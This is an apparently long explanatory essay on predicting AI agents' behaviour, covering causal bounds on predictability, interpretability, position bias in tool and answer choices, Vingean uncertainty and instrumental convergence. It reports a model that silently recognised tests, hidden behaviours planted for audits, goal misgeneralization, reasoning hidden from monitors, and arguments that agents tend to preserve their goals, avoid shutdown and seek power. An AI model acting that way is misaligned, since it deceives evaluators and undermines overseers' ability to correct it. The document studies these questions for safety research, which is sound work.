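The preference gap between decisions B and A is B's expected utility minus A's in the new situation, according to the agent's world model. The observer doesn't know which world model the agent has, so must consider every one that fits the data. If the gap is positive in all of them, the agent will not choose A. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two decisions, the definitions are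 equivalent. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

### Two treatments and a second drug

Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Utility is 1 if the patient gets better and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in unrecorded ways, such as their attitude to health. The AI is grounded, so it correctly predicts how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome follows each treatment.

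The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Two world models that fit all the training data predict different outcomes for these patients. In the table, 1 means the patient gets better.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure in training | A in training | B in training | A with the drug, model 1 | B with the drug, model 1 | A with the drug, model 2 | B with the drug, model 2 |
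|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In training, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%. With the drug, the first model gives A a value of 0.2 and B a value of 0.8, so an AI with that model would choose B. The second model gives A 0.8 and B 0.4, so an AI with that model would choose A. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They disagree about the other three types because the training data had no examples of what happens when those patients' blood pressure changes.

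The observer can still put bounds on the preference gap. In the drug example, types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. B works for both types, while A works only for type 4, who are 20% of patients. The other 60% could respond to either drug in any way. In the worst case for B, A works for all of them and B works for none. B's value is then 0.4 and A's is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the gap in B's favour is −0.4. In the worst case for A, B works for all of them and A works for none, so the gap in A's favour is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

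The observer could rule out one treatment only if the gap in the other's favour were positive even in its worst case. Both worst cases are negative, so the AI might choose either treatment. The data do exclude some possibilities, since without any data both worst cases would be −1.

In this example, the smallest possible gap in B's favour is

$$\Delta_{\min} = q\,(s_B - s_A) - (1 - q)$$

where *q* is the share of training patients whose blood pressure was at level 1, and *s*_A and *s*_B are the treatments' success rates among them. With *q* = 0.4, *s*_B = 1 and *s*_A = 0.5, this gives −0.4. If the success rates stayed the same, *q* would have to be more than two thirds to rule out A. Even if B always worked and A never did, *q* would have to be more than a half. An observer therefore can't obtain this kind of guarantee from situations that were rare in training, however clear the results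 were. Bellot and colleagues prove that the general version of this condition is exact. Whenever an agent fails it, two world models exist that fit everything the observer has seen and recommend different decisions.

### When nobody knows what has changed

Everyone knows that the second drug fixes blood pressure at level 1. Often, though, an observer knows only that something about the patients will be different, as when a hospital opens a clinic in another city. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that some part of the environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The smallest possible gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the AI did in training.

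Even partial information about the new environment can help. Suppose the new patients are older and 90% of them have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40% in training. If the AI knows this, the gap in B's favour for patients at that level is at least −0.55, but the gap in A's favour could still be −1. These bounds do not rule out either treatment.

### What narrows and widens the bounds

Training in more environments can narrow the bounds. Suppose the new situation fixes both a patient's blood pressure and diet. If the AI is also grounded in a trial that fixed only diet, its world model has to fit the results of that trial too, so fewer world models are possible.

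An observer can also predict more by knowing what causes what. The medical example is difficult because unrecorded differences between patients affect both their blood pressure and their response to treatment. If patients at the two levels were otherwise alike, the success rates at level 1 would apply to everyone who took the second drug. B would then have a value of 1 and A a value of 0.5, and the observer could rule out A. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that patients are alike once the observer accounts for some recorded variable, and show that this also narrows the bounds. In both cases, the AI's own world model has to include the assumption, even if the assumption is true.

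Relaxing the assumptions about the AI widens the bounds:

| What the observer assumes about the AI | Lower bound on the gap in B's favour | Lower bound on the gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs about training are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs about training may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It has learned a proxy that counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
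| It has learned a proxy with no known relation to recovery | −1 | −1 |

An agent may also be only approximately rational and fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably avoids a decision only when another is better by more than some amount λ, the observer has to show that the gap is larger than λ, not just positive.

The calculation for a proxy uses only how closely it matched recovery in training, which makes it relevant to cases like CoinRun. The observer doesn't need to know how the proxy and recovery will be related after training, because the bounds allow for every possibility. As a result, the bounds rule out very little.

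These results limit what can be predicted with certainty, but learned agents can still be predictable in practice. A world model counts as possible if it fits the data, however strange it is. Brown and Young trained 108 of their agents without ever putting two objects in the same maze, so bounds of this kind would have ruled out almost nothing about how those agents would choose between objects. Their choices were still fairly predictable, because Brown and Young also knew how similar networks had turned out. Such information can support good predictions but can't guarantee them, since the next agent may be an exception.

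### Evidence from inside the agent

Bellot and colleagues' limits apply to an observer who has only behavioural data. Someone who could read the medical AI's world model would know what it expected for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, and could predict its choice. Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer with only behavioural data can never tell whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

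The maze network shows how much internal evidence can add. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of mazes. It changed in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the 32,768 values at that stage often sent the mouse to a location the researchers chose. But they could not send it everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they had not found.

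Internal signals can also change their meaning outside training. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a study of the same kind of network, examined a channel that is active when the mouse has to go up to reach the cheese. In mazes like those in training, a total activation above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up, but in other mazes it was a less reliable sign. An observer who learned to read this channel on the training mazes would make more errors in new ones. The CoinRun critic's estimates were also misleading, since they looked like a record of the agent's goal but didn't match what the agent did.

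Researchers can partly recover what a language-model agent believes about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity as it moved through the text mazes. The probes recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map can help an observer tell whether an agent went the wrong way because it didn't want the goal or because it was mistaken about where the goal was. For the courier, the equivalent would be finding out whether it believes its battery is full.

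Other methods describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they applied this to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions showed signs of this belief more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's statements hardly ever mentioned it in most of them. This matters for prediction because a model that recognises a test may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate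 reconstruction, but such descriptions can still be false, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

Examining a model's internal activity does not yet consistently work better than careful questioning. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator tried to identify each model's behaviour using different sets of tools. It succeeded most often with tools that only prompt the model and examine its replies, although tools for reading internal activity also helped with some models. In a different test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that investigators who had their descriptions did better than those who did not. Both tests measured whether an investigator could discover something about a model, which is easier to check than a forecast of what the model will do in a new situation.

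What models write may also become harder to rely on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to monitoring their internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy this monitoring.

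## When many means are equally good

An observer can know what an agent wants and believes and still be unable to predict its next move. With a full battery, the courier has 15 shortest routes to the office, and if it cares only about delivering on time, it is indifferent among them. This means it ranks them as exactly equal, so even a small improvement to one would decide the choice. If one route earned an extra 0.01, a courier that never made mistakes would always take it.

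An agent that doesn't know which option is best can look from outside like one that knows the options are equally good. Suppose roadworks have closed either the first street going east or the first street going north, and the courier has no idea which. Both starts have the same expected utility, so it might drive either way, even though one is worse. This courier would have a reason to wait for a traffic report showing which street is closed, whereas one that knows both streets are open and is indifferent between them would have no use for a report.

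A tie may also exist only in the observer's description. All 15 routes satisfy the goal of reaching the office by a shortest route equally well, but the robot may slightly prefer some of them without anybody having noticed. Or its preferences may be incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank two of the routes at all, not even as equals. A small improvement to one of those routes then need not make the robot prefer it.

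### Picking and choosing

Philosophers often discuss ties using the example of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that stands exactly halfway between two identical piles of hay. It has no reason to prefer either pile, so it starves. The donkey is named after Jean Buridan, a 14th-century French philosopher, but the puzzle is older. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) describes a version by the Islamic philosopher al-Ghazali about a man with two equally appetising dates. Al-Ghazali concluded that people must have some capacity to differentiate between similar things. Leibniz thought that small perceptions always favour one option, so a real tie never occurs.

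An observer can predict from a real donkey's hunger that it will eat, but not which pile it will go to. In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, where a person's preferences determine what they take, from picking, where they prefer neither option. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a guest who may take only one sweet from a bowl of identical sweets. The guest's preferences explain why she takes a sweet, but not why she takes this one. Similarly, the delivery goal explains why the courier took one of the 15 shortest routes rather than one of the other 4,081 sequences of six moves. It doesn't explain why the courier turned north at the second corner, beyond the fact that a shortest route went that way.

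Champagne criticises several attempts to explain ties away. Two of them are useful for prediction even if he is right that they fail as accounts of rational choice. One is to bunch the tied options. Someone who likes a red and a blue umbrella equally, and prefers both to a raincoat, will take an umbrella. Champagne asks why we should bunch the umbrellas and not everything that keeps off the rain. An observer who has attributed a goal can answer that the goal determines which options are tied for best, and the raincoat is excluded because it is worse.

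The other attempt is to look for a hidden influence, such as sunlight that makes one pile of hay more noticeable. Champagne objects that this changes the subject, because the two options are then no longer perfectly balanced. But knowing about the sunlight would help an observer who only wants to predict the donkey. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, argues that when reasons fail to single out an option, an agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. That process may be quite regular, and an observer can study it. An agent can also settle a tie by tossing a coin or letting someone else decide, which Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, treats as alternatives to picking. An observer can predict a fair coin toss no better than chance, but an agent that defers to someone is as predictable as that person.

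### Fifteen ways to the office

Knowing the delivery goal cuts the uncertainty about the courier's six moves from 12 bits to about 3.9. The arrival is certain, since all 15 shortest routes reach the office in six moves. If the office were eight blocks east and four north, there would be 495 shortest routes and about 9 bits of uncertainty about the moves, but the arrival would be just as certain.

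The figure of 3.9 bits assumes that the 15 routes are equally likely, which the goal does not imply. A natural assumption is that the courier picks at random, but that is not yet a prediction, because the observer still has to specify what it picks among. It could pick a whole route before it leaves, or toss a coin at every corner where east and north are equally good. These two methods give different odds:

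| How the courier settles ties | First move is east | Drives north twice, then east | Passes the corner two blocks east and one north | Uncertainty about the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the 15 routes with equal odds | 67% | 7% | 60% | 3.9 bits |
| Tosses a coin at each corner | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 3.5 bits |
| Always drives east as far as it can | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |

Ten of the 15 routes start east, because there are ten ways to place the two moves north among the remaining five moves. A courier that picks a whole route at random therefore starts east two times out of three, while the coin-tossing courier does so half the time. The coin-tossing courier also has a one in four chance of driving north twice and then east the rest of the way, because only east moves remain after two moves north.

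The noisy-choice model has the same ambiguity, since its prediction for the first move can depend on how an observer applies it, even when the goal is the same. If the observer applies it at each corner, it gives the two moves even odds because both lead to equally good totals. If the observer applies it to whole paths, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi drivers, it predicts that a courier that rarely makes mistakes will start east two times out of three.

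### Red buses and blue buses

Economists call a similar difficulty the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose a commuter drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the others. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. All three options have the same utility, so the noisy-choice model gives each a probability of one third, and the chance that the commuter drives falls from 50% to 33%. But the colour of a bus gives the commuter no reason to stop driving, so a better prediction is 50% for the car and 25% for each bus.

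The error arises because the formula makes the odds between the car and the red bus depend only on the difference between their utilities, so adding a third option lowers both probabilities by the same proportion. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that this matters for predicting movement, because most paths have many near-duplicates. In their example, a person can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, so the model gives the left path a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, similar to the first, lowers that to 0.25.

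Their correction divides the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\text{path}))}{\sum_{\text{other}} s(\text{path}, \text{other})}$$

R is the path's reward, and the sum runs over all available paths, including the path itself. The similarity *s* is highest for paths with identical features and falls as the features diverge. If the three paths on the right are almost identical and very different from the one on the left, each gets about a third of its usual weight, and the probability of the left path returns to 0.5.

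Bobu and colleagues tested this online by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, people chose the left 47.5% of the time. When a different group of 37 people saw one good path on the left and three on the right, 41% chose the left. The noisy-choice model predicted 23% and the corrected model 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the noisy-choice model's prediction but not from the corrected model's. With only 37 people, this is good evidence against the noisy-choice model but weaker evidence that the corrected model is accurate. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three paths on the right.

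The correction also affects how an observer infers goals. Under the noisy-choice model, an observer learns too little from a path with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who followed each model and found that inference worked best when the observer assumed the model the person was following. They also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. When the researchers inferred a person's preferences from one demonstration and a small sample of alternative paths, the corrected model gave more consistent answers in two of three tasks. It was less consistent when they combined all 12 people's demonstrations.

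The correction does not settle the courier's case, because the observer must still decide which similarities between routes matter, and the delivery goal does not determine that. If the observer compares routes by length alone, all 15 are duplicates and remain equally likely, so the predicted chance that the courier starts east is two in three. If the observer compares them only by their first street, the routes form two groups and the chance is one in two.

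In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) show that a language model that must answer with a single letter follows the noisy-choice formula exactly, if we treat its internal scores for the possible answers as utilities. But when they asked twelve models to choose between two investments, adding a third that was clearly worse than one of them could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other. The formula still holds for each question, but the scores change with the list of options. An observer therefore can't safely apply the odds from a choice between two options to a choice among three.

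### What settles a tie in a learned agent

Training that rewards all 15 routes equally can still produce a habit. If the courier happened to start east on several early trips, the rewards would make it start east more often, which would bring more rewards for starting east. It might eventually stop trying north. Another robot with the same training but different luck could end up always starting north.

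Exposure to text alone can have a similar effect on language models. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B extra training on about 3.5 million tokens (word fragments) of text full of descriptions of one online tool for identifying languages. Before the training, the model picked that tool 0.6% of the time from a group of five that did the same job. Afterwards it picked the tool 12.8% of the time, still less than the 20% expected if it had picked evenly. Most of the increase came in the first third of the training.

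Weak secondary goals can also settle ties. If the courier slightly dislikes turning, only two of the 15 routes are still best, the two with a single turn. If it also slightly dislikes left turns, it will drive north twice and then east. In that case the routes were never tied, and the observer had left something out of the courier's goal. How much this helps depends on how reliably the courier acts on small differences. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, a dislike worth 0.01 per turn changes the odds between two routes by only about 1% for each extra turn. To tell such a dislike from a habit of driving east, an observer could find a delivery where starting east requires more turns.

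The order of options is often the easiest influence to observe. Ordinary software commonly takes the first of several options with equal scores, so anyone who knows the design and the order of the list can predict the result. Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven language models for order effects. They used ten groups of five tools, such as weather services, and 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. Each model saw every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once.

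Some models kept picking a favourite tool, while others favoured a position in the list. About 50% of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's picks would have to change to give all positions equal shares, compared with 17% for the largest Qwen3 model. Giving all tools equal shares would mean changing 25% and 33% of their picks, respectively. Position generally mattered more in groups where no tool was a clear favourite, as we'd expect if position settles ties.

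The best predictor of how often the models picked a tool was how closely its description matched the request, and scrambling the descriptions changed their picks considerably. But a statistical model using this match and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation in how often different tools were picked. The goal of answering the request explained none of it, because all five tools could answer the request.

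Such habits may come from reward models, the programs that score a language model's outputs during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models. A policy that learns from their scores could pick up the same bias, even if nobody intended the order of a list to affect its choices.

### Whether a position effect signals indifference

If a model always takes the first of two equally good options, a choice that changes with the order of the options might be a sign of indifference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues for this interpretation. When researchers asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The paper concludes that GPT-4o expressed indifference by always answering "A", because the question gave it no way to say so directly.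 Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases. For many models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers counted these answers as even odds.

The better predictions are weaker evidence of indifference than they seem. If a model picks a letter for reasons unrelated to the options, averaging over both orders removes the letter's effect, whether the model is indifferent or hasn't engaged with the question. The car example is more convincing because GPT-4o responded when the amount changed a lot. But someone who is strictly indifferent at $3,000 should also take $3,100, and the example doesn't include a change that small.

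Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare the problem to a student who marks the first answer on every question without reading it. An examiner who swaps the options on half the papers will find that the student chose each one 50% of the time, and may mistake this for balanced judgement. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no objectively right answer, 40 times each, with the options in both orders. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time in both orders, so it chose each side exactly 50% of the time. Claude Fable 5 favoured one side 93% of the time.

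Won and colleagues then changed how they accessed the models. Through a subscription client, Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of the dilemmas. This fell to 39% when they used the developer interface directly and to 22% when they also enabled reasoning. A model that answered at random would mostly give the same letter in both orders on about 34%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, enabling reasoning lowered the figure from 100% of the 18 dilemmas to 22%. Won and colleagues do not claim that a model's choices with reasoning enabled reveal its true values. But if these models had been indifferent between the options, reasoning should not have produced such consistent choices, so giving the same letter in both orders was poor evidence of indifference.

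Position effects can also arise when a model doesn't know which answer is right. *Bits or permutations?*, a paper from November 2026, cites an earlier conjecture that order matters most when a model is unsure which of its top two or three answers is correct. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models had to find the right answer in lists of up to 160 candidates. As the lists grew longer, the models' answers shifted towards the beginning, although the right answers were spread evenly. Only one candidate in each list was right, so a model with the goal of answering correctly would not be indifferent between them.

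Buchanan and Foster's results fit either explanation. Moving an investment within the list could change the value a model attached to it, but this changed the model's choice only when two investments were close in value. An observer can try to separate the explanations by changing the question. Telling the model which answer is correct should remove an effect that comes from ignorance. Making one option much better should remove an effect that comes from indifference, but it would make no difference to a model that, like the student, ignores the options.

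### Predicting the pick from past behaviour

An observer can use a model's position bias to predict its answers without knowing the cause. If Opus answers "B" in both orders 20 times out of 20, "B" is a very good prediction for the next answer, although no goal supports it. But the observer has to learn the bias separately for each model. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, describes the size of these biases as well established but their direction as disputed and specific to the model. Their strength also varies widely. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which analyses models' choices between two texts, the order decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%.

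Such habits can be unstable. In the same analysis, GPT-3.5 took the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day. Opus's fixed letters became much rarer when Won and colleagues used another client. A record of past picks is therefore most useful when the model, the surrounding software and the question format stay the same.

Predictions based on goals and those based on habits can fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to use both. If roadworks close a street on the courier's usual route, an observer who knows its goal can still predict that it will take one of the shortest remaining routes, but will have to watch for a while to learn how it picks among them.

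### When a tie matters to other people

Ullmann-Margalit calls picking the realm of "small" decisions but warns that they need not be trivial. The options are equal only for whoever is picking. Suppose a school stands two blocks east and one block north of the courier's starting point, and parents want to know how often the robot will drive past. It will pass the school on 60% of trips if it picks whole routes with equal odds, on 37.5% if it tosses a coin at each corner, and never if it always drives as far east as it can before turning north. All three ways of picking a route are compatible with the delivery goal.

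The companies behind the tools in Blankenstein and colleagues' experiment are in a similar position. Many such companies are paid per request, so a model's habit of picking one tool over another can cost a company most of its business without affecting the user's task. Several of the models also favoured the same tools, so their habits would add up across a market instead of cancelling out. Because small changes to a tool's description can shift which tool a model picks, a company could gain customers by rewording its description without improving its service.

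Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a smaller model list the tools that can handle the request and a program select one of them at random, so that the main model no longer chooses. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, though it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini used the tools much more evenly.

Choosing each tool with equal odds is fair to the companies because each company has one tool on the list. Choosing each route with equal odds would not help the school, since nine of the 15 shortest routes pass it. A small penalty for driving past the school would suit the parents better, and it would not slow deliveries because the other six routes avoid the school. If the courier learned to respond to such a penalty in training, an observer who knew this could rule out the nine routes past the school, which an observer who knew only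 that the courier wants to deliver on time could not do.

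## Predicting the result without predicting the steps

People who play chess against a much stronger program can be almost certain they will lose and still have little idea how. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found he could not write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes more confident that it will win but less able to predict its next move.

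The observer can also be certain of the courier's result without being able to predict the route. But that is because the 15 routes are equally good, whereas Deep Blue may have only one best move, and the observer doesn't know which it is.

### Why the moves are hard to predict

An observer who could predict Deep Blue's move in every chess position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. An observer who plays worse than Deep Blue therefore can't predict its every move. Vinge's principle extends this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents will not be able to predict exactly what more intelligent ones do.

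The argument is compatible with predicting many of the moves, such as a recapture that any competent player would make. It also assumes that the observer has no computer. A reader of Arbital objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, which is true, but nobody would live long enough to finish a game. An observer who ran a second copy of the program could predict its moves much faster. In the experiment by Babu and colleagues, a fresh copy of a language model matched the original's choices almost perfectly, without anyone having to understand them.

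The principle fails in simple domains. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. An agent can also be unpredictable without being clever. It may search among options that people rarely consider and still choose worse ones than a person would, so a surprising move is weak evidence of skill.

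### Random moves with the same odds

Being unsure of an agent's moves is different from believing that they are random. Suppose the observer gives accurate odds for Deep Blue's next move in each position, so that when she gives a move a 5% chance, Deep Blue plays it about 5% of the time. Another opponent chooses its moves at random according to her odds. In any position, she has the same expectations about both opponents' next move. But some of the moves she thinks possible would lose the game, and Deep Blue will avoid them. If those moves have a combined probability of 5% in every position, the random opponent has about a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without playing one.

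How she should react to a surprising move also depends on her opponent. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought was poor, she has probably missed something, but if the random opponent plays the same move, her chances have probably improved.

An observer who uses the noisy-choice model can confuse the two cases, because the model treats whatever the goal doesn't explain as random error. Suppose the courier receives traffic reports that its owner can't see, and it turns north at a certain corner on half of all days. The owner can't do better than even odds in predicting that turn. But a robot that tossed a coin there would sometimes drive into a closed street, which the courier's reports let it avoid, so the owner should expect the courier to be on time more often.

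### When confidence in the result is misplaced

An observer who is confident that Deep Blue will win must assume that it is trying to win and that it plays better than its opponent. If the observer is wrong about the goal, the agent's skill makes the prediction worse. The CoinRun agent was good at dodging enemies, and a more skilful version would have run past the coin to the end of the level even more reliably.

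Knowing that an agent is skilled is also not enough to predict the result when it has several goals. The courier may be excellent at both delivering and recharging, but on a day when it can't do both in time, its skill doesn't determine which goal it will give up.

With a moderately competent agent, the result depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time if a single error is fatal. If it can notice each error and retry that step once with the same chance of success, it will finish about 95% of the time. The courier can turn round after a wrong turn, so its owner can be confident that it will arrive even when unsure how well it will drive.

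Observers can also wrongly conclude that a result is impossible because they can't think of a way to achieve it. Arbital gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They might understand a plan to bring in cold river water, but they would lack the facts needed to see why the air conditioner would work.

### Means that serve almost any goal

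In these examples, the observer had at least some idea of the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some predictions are possible even without knowing the goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, an observer can infer very little about an agent's final goals from its intelligence alone.

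Suppose the courier cares only about parcels and puts no value on its battery, which is low. If it delivers first, it earns 10 today but runs out of power and can't deliver tomorrow's parcel. If it recharges first, it earns 4 today and 10 tomorrow, so it will recharge, just as a robot with a high *w* would. If today's parcel is its last, it will deliver first. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes the same limit for a coffee-fetching robot, which needs to survive only until it has the coffee. Goals with a broader scope would give an agent reasons to pursue means such as energy and survival on a much larger scale.

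A means can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. Bostrom infers from the usefulness of a means that agents will probably pursue it, and predicting what an agent will do depends on that further claim.

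### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests that claim with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He assigns each possible outcome a random number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are drawn independently, every outcome has the same average, and values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it. Sia then takes the act with the highest expected utility. An outcome includes what Sia did to bring it about, so she may care about the act itself, and two different acts never lead to the same outcome.

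In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. With *n* acts, she chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 25% for three acts.

Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance when there are at least three options. If the random values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of Sia's expected utility for act *A* is

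$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_{W} P_A(W)^2}$$

where P_A(*W*) is the probability of outcome *W* if she does *A*. An act with one certain outcome has a standard deviation of σ, and an act with four equally likely outcomes has half that, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia can choose one certain act or either of two acts with four equally likely outcomes, she will choose the certain one about 40% of the time.

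The next bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose that if Sia changes them, she will later choose prize *a*, but if she keeps them, she can choose whichever of *a* and *b* she now prefers. The three possible outcomes are changing and getting *a*, keeping and getting *a*, and keeping and getting *b*. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times in three.

A similar calculation gives a bias towards having more choices later. If Sia can take only one of ten different prizes, offered one a day, she will take the first only if she likes it best, so she will wait nine times out of ten.

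Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or more resources. Better thinking could leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she will decide once she is cleverer. A preference for having more choices later doesn't always protect her either. In Gallow's example, she can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things equal, Sia will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices.

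Even the biases Gallow finds may not make any particular act likely. He compares them to people's preference for round numbers. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either.

### A defence of convergence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the best formal reply. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery gives a probability to each outcome. If one path offers every lottery another offers, plus some extra ones, an agent with random desires is more likely to take it. If the path extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it and will accept at least a small risk to do so.

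Several items on Bostrom's list roughly fit this description. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leaves the world much as it would have been without the agent. An agent that receives free information can ignore it. Money and energy fit less well, because the claim that they help with every goal is an idealisation.

Tarsney and Gallow differ partly over what the agent can care about. In Tarsney's main model, the agent doesn't mind which of two paths it takes to the same outcome. Gallow's Sia might dislike the act of surviving or of gathering information, so no path offers her everything that another does. Tarsney accepts that no choice would be almost certain if agents could have such dislikes. He suggests a weaker tendency towards power might remain, since an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like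 it.

His results also give no ranking for many realistic choices, where each option has advantages the other lacks. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The other path lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the best expected utility on each path if the agent values every outcome at either 0 or 1.

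| What the agent likes | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome except one | 1 | 0.83 |
| Only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't say which path an agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both avoid this problem and rank every pair of situations.

Thorstad objects to a related 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which considers the ways of reassigning an agent's values among the possible states and counts how many favour each option. Being shut down is a single state with no way out, so most assignments favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same method implies that most agents will tend to go there. But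 a sensible agent might see little difference between its states, just as a commuter sees little difference between a red bus and a blue one. If so, counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Gallow's second bias supports Bostrom's claim that agents will tend to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Suppose Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second, so she never neglects a goal while she has it.

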